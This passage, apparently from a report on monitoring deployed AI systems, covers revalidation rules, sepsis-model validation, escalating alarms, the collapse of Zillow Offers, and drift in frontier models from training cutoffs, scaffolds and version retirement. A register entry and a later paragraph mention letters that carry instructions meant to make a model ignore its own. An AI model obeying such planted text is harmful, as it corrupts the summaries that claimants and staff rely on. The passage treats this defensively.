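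US government agencies have a looser schedule. The Office of Management and Budget's memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before use, then monitor them and have people review them periodically. The monitoring must be able to detect changes in the system, its context or its data. The memo sets no interval for the human reviews, whereas the 2024 memo it replaced required one at least once a year.

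Article 72 of the EU's AI Act places the duty on the developer of a high-risk system. The developer must plan how to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, including data from deployers, and must use it to check that the system still complies with the Act. Including deployers' data helps because often the developer can change the model but only the deployer sees what happens to people. Article 72 doesn't set an interval either. The Act originally applied these rules to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by their own EU safety rules.

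Revalidating at fixed intervals helps prevent neglect. Adding a duty to respond to changes helps keep a deployer from waiting for the next scheduled date when something has obviously happened. Deployers can adopt both rules without waiting for a regulator to require them.

### How many hospitals test on their own patients

Hospitals that buy a model from a supplier often rely on the supplier's tests. Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues analysed a 2023 national survey in *Current use and evaluation of artificial intelligence and predictive models in US hospitals* (2025). About 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested models for accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had tested them for bias. The figures are self-reported and do not show how good the tests were.

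The Epic Sepsis Model, whose alerts surged in the spring of 2020, shows why local tests matter. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have needed an alert threshold of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta would have needed 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more patients than it expected, or give its staff far more alerts.

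Even with the right local thresholds, the workload differed between sites. The published rates imply about 25 correct flags and 160 false ones per 1,000 visits at Michigan, compared with about 11 correct flags and 40 false ones at MetroHealth in Cleveland, where sepsis was rarer and the model ranked patients better.

### Running the old and new models side by side

If revalidation leads to a new version, the deployer needs to know whether it is better than the old one. Comparing the old version's results from last year with the new version's from this year is risky, because the patients may have changed too. The four health systems avoided this problem by running both versions on the same patients. After the switch, the new version triggered the alerts, while the old one kept calculating scores that staff did not see.

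The new version did better at every site. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With thresholds that caught 60% of cases, the new version's precision was 13–26% and the old one's was 7–14%. To find 60 patients with sepsis, staff have to assess about 860 flagged patients at a precision of 7%, and about 460 at 13%.

Using the same patients also makes the comparison more sensitive. Suppose two models each judge 1,000 cases, and the old one gets 900 right and the new one 920. If they judged separate groups of patients, two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 12% of the time. If they judged the same patients, only the cases on which they disagree matter. Suppose they disagree on 60 cases, and the new model is right in 40 of them. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven only about 1% of the time.

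This design is biased towards the live model. When the live model raises an alert, a doctor may order the blood cultures and antibiotics that the study used to identify sepsis. The alert can then look correct partly because it prompted the treatment, whereas the silent model's predictions can't affect treatment. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the new version's accuracy. They would ideally have run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. The share of patients with sepsis stayed close to its historical level after the switch, which suggests the effect was small.

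A deployer can reduce the problem by running the comparison twice. In the first stage, the old model stays live while the new one runs silently, which favours the old one. In the second, they swap roles. If the new model does better both times, its alerts cannot fully explain the result. The first stage also lets the hospital set the new model's threshold before any nurse sees its alerts.

The comparison still doesn't show why the new version was better. All four health systems had tuned it on their own past patients, so some of the gain may have come from the local data and some from the new design. Silently running a third model, with the old design and weights recalculated from the same local data, would help separate the two effects. The distinction matters to a hospital deciding whether to buy a replacement or retrain its current model.

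Both versions also need testing on the patients the comparison leaves out. The supplier advises against relying on the new version's scores in the first hour unless blood count results are available. The study therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without those results, who made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The new version gave no usable warning for these patients.

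In August 2025, three years after the new version came out, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old one. Several independent studies had found that the old version performed poorly. Some organisations may have had good reasons to wait, but they could run the new version silently for a few months to find out what they lose by waiting.

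## Deciding who may act on a warning

The Justice Department took more than a year to correct PATTERN's faulty weights after its consultants found them. A review, a chart or a complaint can give an organisation a reason to act, but someone still has to judge how urgent the problem is, find its cause and decide what to do with the model in the meantime.

### From an alarm to a decision

The first step is triage, which means deciding how quickly an alarm needs attention. Whoever receives it should check whether the monitor itself is working, how many decisions the problem could affect, and how badly. Splitting the data by group can help distinguish an internal fault from a change in the outside world. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes a case at a financial technology company where a model's predictions shifted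 for every customer group, with more false alarms in some and more missed cases in others. The team suspected an internal fault because an outside change, such as a national holiday, tends to affect only some groups. The cause was the failure of a service that supplied the team's data.

Diagnosis can take much longer. The same team once spent two weeks tracing a rise in false alarms to a changed setting in how it loaded its source data. Another team had a diagram of how data flowed through its system and saw straight away which filter was removing cases. Most teams had no such diagram. They recorded each new version of their software and settings, but nobody automatically compared the dates of those changes with the dates of alarms. Marking every change on the monitoring charts would be an easy improvement.

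Escalation passes the problem to somebody with the authority to decide. It should have a deadline, because people can often limit the harm before they understand the cause. If an organisation waits two weeks for a full diagnosis, it may let a faulty model run for all that time.

### Choosing a response

| Response | When it makes sense | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| **Recalibrate** | The model still ranks cases well, but its probabilities are wrong | Needs recent outcomes and cannot repair the ranking |
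| **Retrain** | The link between features and outcomes has changed, and the change will probably last | Takes time, and the new model may learn from a passing event or faulty labels |
| **Restrict** | The fault affects one group, place or type of decision | Staff must handle those cases another way |
| **Pause** | Serious harm is possible and nobody yet knows the cause | Loses the benefits of a model that may be sound |
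| **Withdraw** | The model never fitted, or no repair is likely to make it safe enough | Loses the benefits permanently |

If the trouble began with an update, going back to the previous version may be quicker than any of these. One practitioner told Leest and colleagues that retraining often backfired after a temporary event, as it seems to have done with the surgery model in Munich. Retraining is still tempting because software can do it without people meeting to decide.

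The available tools cover only part of this list. For the response stage, Naveed and colleagues name only automatic retraining and automatic blocking or correction of unacceptable outputs. Pausing or withdrawing a model is mostly a management decision, so it depends on who is responsible for the problem.

### Where alerts stall

Leest and colleagues held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners in banking, e-commerce and technology. Data engineers usually checked the source data, machine-learning engineers monitored the predictions, and business staff often set the rules that turned predictions into actions. Alerts tended to stall between these teams. Engineers who saw strange predictions often had no control over the data that caused them, and a team that found a fault in the data could not tell whether it mattered to anyone further along the pipeline.

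The teams could also disagree about whether anything was wrong. Data scientists tended to call a model correct if its predictions matched the true frequencies, while business staff wanted it to trigger the expected number of actions. In most sessions, people relied on informal complaints from colleagues to find errors.

Four of the seven sessions involved teams at an early stage of monitoring, so the results may understate how well experienced teams do. But the two-week search took place at the only organisation the researchers rated as advanced.

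Naveed and colleagues' wider review, which includes eight interview studies with 126 people, supports this. None of its 94 sources describes monitoring a whole system from incoming data to business results. Setting thresholds is often only partly automated. The review lists ownership of requirements, escalation and action among the problems that remain open. Setting a threshold takes knowledge from at least two people, because an engineer can estimate how often it will give a false alarm, but someone who runs the service has to say how much harm a missed failure would do.

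Incentives make this harder. Participants in the NIST workshops told Rao and colleagues that developers are under pressure to move fast even where mistakes are dangerous, and that companies have little reason to build monitoring that customers won't pay for. They also said qualified staff are in short supply, which can leave an organisation overconfident and with blind spots. Some said companies lack incentives to report incidents. These are practitioners' opinions, and nobody measured how often such pressures delay a response. Still, a manager whose targets depend on a model shouldn't be the only person who can stop it, particularly if errors bring in money, as Michigan's fraud penalties did.

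### When the vendor holds the model

Ownership is harder to settle when the vendor and the user are separate organisations. Rao and colleagues report that developers often don't know how people use their models unless deployers tell them. Deployers may be unable to share their records, because logs can contain personal data or because the vendor has promised business customers privacy. Users struggle to check new features as fast as vendors release them.

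Sharing totals instead of individual records would solve part of this problem. Suppose 20 hospitals use the same alert, half of its flags are normally correct, and each hospital checks 30 flags a month. If precision falls to 40%, a single hospital is unlikely to be sure, because the standard error of its own figure is about nine percentage points. The standard error for all 600 flags together is about two points, so the vendor would see the fall clearly. But the pooled figure could hide a failure at one hospital, so each hospital also has to keep checking its own figure.

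The contract should set out who does what. The user needs notice of updates, the option to stay on the old version while testing the new one, and the right to switch the model off without a penalty. The vendor needs outcome totals and a named contact. The contract should also require the vendor to tell every customer when one of them finds a serious fault. Without such terms, each side can reasonably assume that the other is monitoring the model.

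### How Zillow Offers lost its money

Zillow runs the most visited property website in the United States. In 2018 it began buying homes through a service called Zillow Offers. It used an algorithm to help set cash offers, repaired the homes it bought and tried to resell them quickly. Zillow Group's chief executive, Rich Barton, said on the *Z Q3 2021 Earnings Call* (2021) that the business depended on forecasting prices three to six months ahead. The company aimed to stay within two percentage points of breaking even on its homes.

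Zillow could be sure whether a forecast was right only when it sold the home, and it kept buying in the meantime. In early 2021 prices rose faster than it had forecast, so its offers were too low and it bought fewer homes than planned. Allen Parker, the finance chief, said the company then decided to speed up its purchases. It bought 1,856 homes in the first quarter, 3,805 in the second and 9,680 in the third. It sold only 3,032 in the third quarter, according to Michigan Public (2021). The homes on its books were worth $491 million at the end of 2020 and $3.76 billion nine months later (Zillow Group, *Exhibit 99.2*).

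Then price growth slowed. Lambert (2021), in *Where Zillow says home prices are headed in 2022*, described more homes coming onto the market that October and far fewer bidding wars. Prices were still rising, but not fast enough to protect Zillow's margin. If a buyer plans to hold a home for five months and expects prices to grow 1.5% a month, but they grow only 0.5% a month, the home will sell for about 5% less than expected, which is more than twice that margin.

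Zillow made 5.8% on its homes in the second quarter, before interest, and expected to lose 5–7% in the fourth. At the third quarter's average resale price of about $387,000, the difference was roughly $45,000 a home.

In mid-October the company stopped signing new contracts to buy homes for the rest of the year. National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* reports that Zillow blamed a renovation backlog and a lack of capacity. On 2 November Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close the service and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million and expected to lose another $240–265 million in the fourth quarter. The October pause came too late to prevent most of that further loss, which would come from homes the company had already agreed to buy but did not yet own.

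### Noticing or acting?

Barton blamed the forecasts, which had been wrong in both directions by much more than the company thought possible. The investors who sued Zillow blame its managers. Their *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that, under a plan called Project Ketchup, the company added as much as 7% to the prices its system and analysts suggested. Some employees complained that Zillow was paying too much, but the newspaper found that managers mostly did not address their concerns or told them the model was working as intended.

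No court has yet tested these allegations. A judge let most of the case proceed (Midpage, *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc*), and Law360 lists a trial for September 2027 (*Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*). Zillow has asked the US Supreme Court to overturn a ruling that lets the investors sue as a group (Real Estate News, 2026).

If the allegations are true, the add-ons could explain much of the loss. The write-down was about 7.5% of the cost of the homes on Zillow's books, and the alleged add-ons were 4–8%. But part of the add-ons may only have corrected offers that were too low, so these figures don't prove that the model was sound.

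Zillow also had ways to notice sooner. Its accountants calculated the write-down by comparing what the homes had cost with the latest estimate of what they would sell for, and the company could have made this comparison every week without waiting for sales. The rise in purchases was also a warning, although it looked like success. Suppose a model overvalues half of all homes by 5% and undervalues the rest by 5%. If 15% of owners accept the high offers and 5% accept the low ones, one offer in ten succeeds, which is close to Zillow's actual rate. But three quarters of the homes the company buys will be overpriced, and it will overpay by 2.5% on average even though the model's valuations are right on average.

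On balance, the managers failed more in how they responded to the problem than in noticing it. By spring they knew their forecasts could be badly wrong. They raised their offers to correct for the direction of the error, but they also bought five times as many homes before they had evidence that the new prices were right. A large forecasting error was a reason to risk less money for a few months.

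Zillow's final decision was better. It withdrew the model because it could not afford the errors it now expected, even after repairs. Barton said the company could have blamed extraordinary events, adjusted its models and carried on, and he thought it could solve the forecasting problems in most markets. But the business needed to be far larger to make steady profits, and at 10 or 20 times the size, similar errors could have endangered the whole company. Zillow could also rely on a profitable core business, which must have made closing easier.

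### Why people discount warnings they can see

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan examined why NASA kept flying the space shuttle despite visible signs of trouble in the years before Challenger was lost. Engineers had found damage to the rubber seals after earlier flights. Each time, they analysed it, judged the risk acceptable and let the shuttle fly again, and each safe return made the next decision easier. The engineers were mostly following the rules, but they had come to accept seal damage as normal, a process Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance. Something similar happens when a team raises an alert threshold each time an alarm turns out to be harmless.

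Barry Turner's *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) draws on official inquiries into British accidents. It describes an incubation period in which warning signs build up but nobody puts them together, because they don't fit what people believe. Turner noticed that organisations often dismissed complaints from outsiders, and that one obvious problem could distract them from a more dangerous one. At Zillow, the shortage of purchases may have been such a distraction.

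These ideas explain too much if people apply them only after a disaster. Suppose 60 of 100 organisations have ignored a staff complaint about a model, and three of those 60 later have a serious failure. An investigator who studies only the three failures will find an ignored complaint every time, although 95% of the organisations that ignored one had no such failure. Almost any organisation tolerates a few faults that would look damning in an inquiry. Vaughan's and Turner's work is more useful as a reason to follow Leveson's advice and agree in advance what result would stop the model.

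### How sure to be before pausing

Waiting for proof is usually a mistake, because a needless pause and a late one rarely cost the same. Let N be the cost of pausing a model that turns out to be sound, and L the net harm avoided by pausing one that is failing. If p is the probability that it is failing, pausing has the lower expected cost when pL > (1 − p)N, or

p > N / (N + L).

Suppose a benefits agency is considering pausing its fraud model for two weeks. A needless pause would cost £20,000 in extra work and missed fraud. If the model is failing, pausing would prevent £180,000 of harm to people it would wrongly accuse. The agency should pause if the probability of failure is above 20/(20 + 180), or 10%.

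The threshold depends heavily on whether the agency can repair the harm afterwards. If refunds and apologies would repair most of it, waiting does less damage.

| Harm the agency could repair later | Lasting harm (L) | Pause above |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | £18,000 | 53% |
| 50% | £90,000 | 18% |
| None | £180,000 | 10% |
| None, and some people would also lose their homes | £1,980,000 | 1% |

The threshold also falls when outcome data are slow to arrive. If the agency would otherwise run the model for 12 weeks before learning whether the warning was right, the £180,000 becomes £1.08 million and the threshold falls from 10% to about 2%.

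To use the rule, the agency has to turn an alarm into a probability of failure. Suppose the model has a 2% chance of failing in any given week, and the alarm sounds in 80% of weeks with a failure and 5% of weeks without one. After one alarm, the odds of a failure are (2/98) × (80/5), or about 0.33, which is a probability of about 25%. After a second, independent alarm, the probability is about 84%.

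Restricting the model may be better than either pausing it entirely or leaving it running unchanged. Suppose suspending only the automatic penalties costs the agency £4,000 and prevents £160,000 of the £180,000 in harm. That is worth doing above a probability of 2.4%. A full pause costs another £16,000 and prevents another £20,000 of harm, so it is worth doing only above 44%. The agency should therefore suspend penalties after the first alarm and pause the whole model after the second.

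These figures are guesses, and the agency might be tempted to leave out harm that falls on claimants rather than on its own budget. N also has to include any irreversible harm from pausing, such as the death of a patient whose sepsis a working alert would have detected.

The same formula shows why the agency needs a fallback before a warning arrives. If it has dismissed the staff who used to check claims by hand, a two-week pause might cost £200,000 instead of £20,000. The threshold would rise from 10% to 53%, and managers could sensibly keep running a model that had an even chance of being broken. Hiring and training people takes longer than the emergency lasts, so the agency needs to have enough trained staff, working instructions and access to the records while the model is still running well.

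### Automatic stops and human judgement

An automatic stop works at night, and it enforces a limit that people set when they were calm, even if someone later argues for an exception. But with the false-alarm rate above, it would also stop a sound model 2.6 times a year. Requiring two independent alarms in the same week would reduce this to about once in eight years, but would catch only 64% of failures in their first week instead of 80%. Software also lacks context. One practitioner told Leest and colleagues that the tricky thing about their measures is that "they naturally go up or down".

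Automatic stops are appropriate when harm builds up quickly or is hard to reverse, provided the signal is clear and the fallback is safe. A person should decide whether to stop the model when a pause could itself hurt people or when the most likely explanation for the warning is a marketing campaign.

An automatic limit on how many decisions can go ahead before their results are known is a useful compromise. If Zillow had limited itself to buying 1.5 homes for every one it sold, it could have bought only about 4,500 homes in the third quarter, instead of 9,680. If the market had kept accelerating, the limit would have cost Zillow some profit. It would have worked only if the managers chasing the purchase target could not lift it themselves.

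Stopping a model should be easier than restarting it. The employee on duty could be allowed to pause it for up to three days without asking permission, and should not be penalised if the pause turns out to be unnecessary. Restarting the model, or extending the pause, could require approval from someone who has seen the evidence and isn't responsible for meeting the model's targets. A standing committee that can meet quickly, like the one responsible for the sepsis alert at Michigan's hospital, can do this. If nobody with that authority replies within the three days, the model should stay off as long as the fallback is safe.

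## What can stop being true around a frontier model

A sepsis alert or a fraud score does one job, so its deployer knows which later events to compare with its predictions. A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at the time of its release, might explain a regulation, draft a letter and write software in the same hour. There is no standard outcome data for all these tasks, and it isn't obvious what precision or calibration would mean for a letter.

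The developer tests the model's general abilities, and then many companies and public bodies build it into their own services. Each usually adds a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Each also adds a scaffold, the software and tools around the model, which might let it search the web or run programs. Rao and colleagues point out that the same input can produce different outputs, and that a deployer has to monitor servers, tools and filters as well as the model. A test result therefore describes a model with a particular prompt and scaffold, and either can change while the model stays the same.

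### Knowledge that ends at the cutoff

A model learns most of its facts from text that its developer collected before a certain date, called the training cutoff. That date can be hard to establish. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that several models had more than one partial cutoff, possibly from different stages of training. Some models gave a date earlier than their actual cutoff and also invented events from long after it.

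After a model's training cutoff, the right answer to a question can change while the question stays the same, which is a form of concept drift. A newer model may know about the change but not use it. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34 and abolished all its districts. Phan and Nguyen (2026), in *ViAdminShift*, asked 67 models which province various old addresses now belong to. At least 20 models counted as knowing about the reform because they answered correctly for at least half of the affected addresses when the question mentioned it. When the question didn't mention it, 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone at most 11% of the time. Most of the errors gave only the old province, with no hint of a change.

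The training data presumably contains more text from before the reform than from after it. Two recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, gave the new province alone about half the time without prompting. The other seven Claude models with knowledge of the reform, including Haiku 5.5, did so at most 10% of the time.

### What a date in the prompt repairs

Phan and Nguyen found that the obvious fix, telling the model today's date, works better or worse depending heavily on where the date is placed. The table shows how often models gave only the old province for 80 addresses that left the province out. "Reasoning" means the model works through the problem before answering.

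| Position of the date | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| **System prompt** | 68–100% for 10 of 12 models | 70–78% for GPT-6 and Kimi K3 |
| **Question ("as of" month and year)** | 10–86% for seven of eight models | 0% for seven of eight models |

These are single runs, and the researchers planned the comparison after seeing their main results, but the differences are large. A tool for looking up the date did little by itself, because with reasoning off, five of six models never used it. A date could also cause new mistakes. For places whose province had not changed, it lowered the accuracy of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 by about 20 percentage points, because the models wrongly assigned some of these places to neighbouring provinces. A test of outdated knowledge should therefore include facts that have stayed the same.

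A model can also state the right date without using it. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave models the opening "In [year] there" and looked for the year at which the likely next word changed from "was" to "is" or "will". In 13 models that had not been further trained as assistants, that year was on average within 10 months of the training cutoff. They then tested a small model, which they had trained to follow a year in its system prompt, with 351 different years. It stated the right year 94.6% of the time, but its choice of tense matched that year only 1.7% of the time. The best of the larger models stated the right year 100% of the time and matched the tense 53% of the time. All of these models are much smaller than frontier models, but asking a model for the date is a poor test of whether it will use the date.

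Changing the date can even affect answers that have nothing to do with time. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models with every date in 2024 in the system prompt, keeping everything else the same. On mathematics problems, a model's scores on its best and worst dates differed by as much as 14 percentage points. No date was consistently better, so this is noise, and two ordinary days would usually differ by less than the best and worst of a whole year. For example, one model's scores on a general-knowledge test had a range of 2.1 points, but their standard deviation was only 0.78% of their average. Still, a deployer who compares this month's test with last month's should use the same date in both prompts. That isn't always possible, because some providers insert the date themselves.

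### What search repairs

Access to a search engine helps much more. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested seven model configurations on 225 facts that had changed after 16 February 2026, giving each the same search results. Search raised their accuracy at checking claims by 27–42 percentage points. Their accuracy on open questions reached 86–95%.

Many of the remaining errors came from answers based on search snippets, the few lines a search engine shows under each link. In August 2026, the researchers asked GPT-5.6 Luna, which had its own search tool, whether Alex Chriss was PayPal's chief executive. It ran one search, opened none of the 18 results and answered that he was, although Enrique Lores had taken over in March. In the controlled tests, 6.4% of answers were out of date when the model had opened no page, compared with 1.3% when it had opened a page and cited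 it.

Those figures alone don't prove that reading more would help, because models might behave differently on harder questions. A further test makes it likely that it would. One model accepted 14 of 50 outdated sports claims when it had to find the right page, and none when the researchers put the page in its prompt. A smaller model still accepted 8 of 49, down from 16, so a model can give the old answer even when the new one is in its prompt.

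Laws are harder because the newest version isn't always the right one. For *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) wrote 115 questions about German laws that changed after November 2024. In one, a tenant objects to an eviction notice by email in February 2025. The objection is valid, but until the end of 2024 the law required a signed letter. The table shows how often each model reached the right conclusion.

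| Model | No tools | Web search | Dated statutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ChatGPT-5.1** | 40% | 47% | 83% |
| **Claude Sonnet 3.7** | 24% | 63% | 83–87% |

In the last column, software read the date of the events in the question and retrieved only the laws in force at that time. The 40% is less impressive than it looks, because many questions had a yes-or-no answer, and none of ChatGPT-5.1's answers without tools had fully correct reasoning. On separate questions that required an older version of the law, models with web search scored 20–24 points lower for events before late 2014 than for later ones. A search engine probably tends to return the current law, which is wrong for an old case.

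### The same model with better tools

Developers test what a model can do before release, partly to decide which safeguards it needs. People can later raise its capability without retraining it, for example by changing its scaffold. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, gave models 39 tasks that involved rerunning the code behind published research. GPT-5.4 solved 51% of them with one scaffold and 95% with another. Claude Opus 4.6 solved all of them with the scaffold on which GPT-5.4 did worst, so a tester who tries only one scaffold can badly underestimate a model. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), the small model GPT-5.4 mini gained 17–22 percentage points from a scaffold it wrote itself.

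A larger computing budget has a similar effect. Models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models solved about 8% of its cybersecurity tasks only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens. It also found that each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If each doubling added four points, and prices fell until the same money bought eight times as many tokens, the success rate would rise by 12 points without any change to the model.

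Researchers disagree about how much scaffolds matter for stronger models. METR, which evaluates AI capabilities, compared its own simple scaffolds with the developers' coding products in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) and found no significant difference for Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5. In *Beyond the Model* (2026), the advantage of a more elaborate scaffold fell from 9.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 4.1 with Claude 4 Sonnet. But Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, found differences of up to 28 points between scaffolds on the same model, and the most capable Anthropic model gained the most on harder tasks. These results can all be true if a good simple scaffold already brings out most of a model's ability on some tasks, while a poor one leaves much of that ability unused.

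The practical risk is that nobody retests the model when better tools appear. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes a developer that promised to re-evaluate its deployed models before major updates but did not explain how it accounts for later enhancements. If a customer connects the model to a better tool, the developer has not updated anything, so the promise might not apply.

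### Users, attackers and other AI systems

Users can change what a model is used for without changing any software. Staff might start by using a model to improve the wording of letters, then ask it whether a claimant qualifies. The developer may never have tested the model on that question for their country, and the deployer tested it only on letters.

People also come to rely on a model more as they get used to it. Suppose 5% of its drafts contain a mistake and staff at first catch 80% of those mistakes, so 1% of letters go out wrong. If a year of mostly good drafts makes staff less careful and they catch only 30%, 3.5% go out wrong, even though the model is as accurate as before. Reliance can also be emotional. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* describes users who campaigned to keep GPT-4o, and a critic who thought the campaign showed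 that the model had become too good at pleasing people. OpenAI kept other versions of GPT-4o for longer. The article is weak evidence of how common such attachment is, but it shows that reliance can make a model harder to withdraw.

Attackers also learn new methods, now with help from AI, while a developer can test safeguards only against the methods it knows or can invent. AISI measures the length of the cybersecurity tasks AI can complete by how long they take human experts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and had revised the figure to 4.7 months by February 2026. Over a year, the first rate implies growth by a factor of 2.8 and the second by 5.9. Newer models then exceeded the earlier projections. A security review that assumed the slower rate would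 have been out of date within months.

Other AI systems can also change a model's results. Phan and Nguyen had one model, which had the date, rewrite each question before six others answered it. All six gave fewer outdated answers. But the rewriting model also inserted the old province as a fact into 7 of the 80 questions about places whose province had changed, and accuracy fell by 8–12 points for places whose province had not. Testing the six models without the rewriting model would not have revealed these errors.

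### How long a model stays in use

Developers retire hosted models, which run on the provider's computers, fairly quickly. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists 11 dated versions retired between July 2025 and November 2026. Measured from the dates in their names, they lasted 12–25 months, with a median of about 14. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's newest general model, will stay available until at least 9 November 2027. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model.

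OpenAI has announced shutdown dates for its older text models that give them between about 12 months (GPT-5.4 nano) and 30 months (GPT-4o mini). It normally gives at least six months' notice for general models and three for specialised ones, but may give only two weeks for previews. When it shuts down a model, it also shuts down any fine-tuned versions, which are copies with extra training for a customer's own task.

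Anthropic retires models because keeping them available is costly and complex, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. It has promised to preserve their weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so it could bring a retired model back.

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't retire the model, because anybody can download and run a copy that the developer can't delete or update. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a version of Llama 2 with a training cutoff of September 2022. The model gave outdated answers to 190 of 3,511 questions, compared with 18 to 76 for five newer models. The researchers chose to run this model, so the result doesn't show how many real services still use models that old. Deployers also benefit from published weights, because they can keep a model for as long as they need it.

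### Pinned versions and silent updates

Many providers let a deployer pin a model, which means choosing a dated version, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, instead of a name that may later point to a newer model. The deployer's test results still apply to a pinned model, but its knowledge becomes more outdated every month. An unpinned model may have more recent knowledge, but its answers, tone or refusals can change suddenly, and the old test results then apply to a model the service no longer uses.

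A pinned model version can still be replaced as it nears retirement. Change Radar's *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, which tracks notices to customers, reports that Microsoft scheduled automatic upgrades of standard GPT-4o deployments from 9 March 2026, about three weeks before the model's retirement. Phan and Nguyen warn that a hosted model can also change while its name stays the same. When they used GPT-5.5 through one reseller, the model had the current date even though their prompts had not supplied it.

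A deployer can tell a changed model from a changed world by testing it on two sets of questions, one with answers that never change, such as a calculation from figures in the prompt, and one with answers that staff keep up to date. If results fall on both sets, somebody has probably changed the model, its prompt or its scaffold. If they fall only on the second, the world has probably changed. For a service that affects people's rights, pinning the model version is the better choice, as long as the deployer runs both sets and plans for the version's retirement.

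### Five entries for a benefits service

Suppose a national benefits agency builds a hosted frontier model into its staff software in January 2027 and plans to use it for three years. The model answers staff questions about the rules, summarises claimants' letters and drafts replies. Staff check every draft, and only they can change a claim. The agency's assumption register could begin with these entries, which use illustrative thresholds.

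| Assumption | Owner | Signal and threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rules:** answers follow the rules in force on the date that matters to the claim | Head of benefits policy | Notice of any rule change; any wrong answer in a monthly test of 60 questions | Correct the stored rules and the system prompt; staff look up the affected rule themselves until the model passes |
| **Version:** the model in use is the one the agency tested | Head of IT | Retirement notice; changed answers to more than 5% of 200 fixed questions, weekly | Ask the provider what changed; test any replacement silently before switching |
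| **Tools:** the model can read records but not alter them | Head of security | Any request to add a tool, change the scaffold or raise the token budget | Retest the whole system first; enforce the limit in the database, not just in the prompt |
| **Checking:** staff catch about 80% of mistakes in drafts | Head of quality | Staff miss 14 or more of 40 planted mistakes, quarterly | Reduce caseloads; require staff to record the rule they checked |
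| **Letters:** claimants' letters contain no instructions aimed at the model | Head of fraud prevention | News of a new attack; any letter that makes the model ignore its instructions in a monthly test | Stop automatic summaries for that type of letter until the agency has a defence |

The 60 questions about rules should include 20 about recent changes, 20 about claims from before a change and 20 about rules that have stayed the same. If a weekly payment rises from £90 to £95 in April, and a claimant asks in May about a missed payment from March, the right answer is £90. The agency should give the model a library of dated rules, and its software should add the relevant date to each question. Even then, a model with the 87% accuracy that Claude Sonnet 3.7 achieved with dated statutes would get about eight answers wrong each month. Switching off the whole service after every error would make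 it useless, so the response covers only the affected rule.

The version entry will almost certainly apply. None of the retired or retiring versions above lasted three years, and at Anthropic's median of 14 months the agency would need at least two replacements. Sixty days' notice is tight, because two weeks to adapt the prompts, four weeks of silent running and two weeks for approval would take 56 days. The agency should therefore start testing a likely successor when it comes out, rather than wait for the retirement notice.

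A deployer should also keep its own copies of its prompts, test questions and results. OpenAI scheduled both its prompt storage service and its evaluation tools to close on 30 November 2026. A deployer that kept everything there could have lost its baseline while its model was still running.

The planted mistakes measure staff's reliance on the model, which tests of the model alone would not measure. If staff catch 80% of mistakes, they will miss 14 or more out of 40 only about 2% of the time, so that result would be good evidence that they have become less careful. Before the letters go out, somebody has to remove any planted mistakes that staff missed.

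The letters entry may need revision sooner than the others. Claimants will increasingly use their own AI assistants to write to the agency, and an assistant might include text that changes the summary without the claimant intending it. A list of known malicious phrases would not catch this. The monthly test should therefore include letters written by current AI assistants as well as letters that imitate the latest attacks.

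## How frontier developers find out that something has changed

The developer of a frontier model has to notice changes across millions of users and thousands of other companies' services. It has several sources of information, each of which misses some changes. The speeds in this table are rough.

| Source | What it can reveal | Speed | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Usage analysis** | New topics and purposes | Weeks to months | Rare uses; whether the answers were right |
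| **Repeated evaluations** | Changes on tasks with a known test | Hours | Anything without a test; faults outside the tested setup |
| **User reports** | Problems that people can recognise | Hours to weeks | Mistakes that look right; complaints that go to another company |
| **Staff use** | Odd tone, failures in long tasks | Often before release | Uses unlike the staff's own |
| **Safety monitoring** | Known types of misuse and dangerous action | Seconds to days | New types; places the monitor does not cover |
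| **Outside researchers** | Problems the developer did not look for | Weeks to months | Private conversations; models they cannot access |

Evidence that monitoring works is especially scarce for generative AI, according to Naveed and colleagues. The most useful evidence is therefore developers' own accounts of what they missed, although companies choose what to publish and have reasons to present themselves favourably.

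### Counting what people ask

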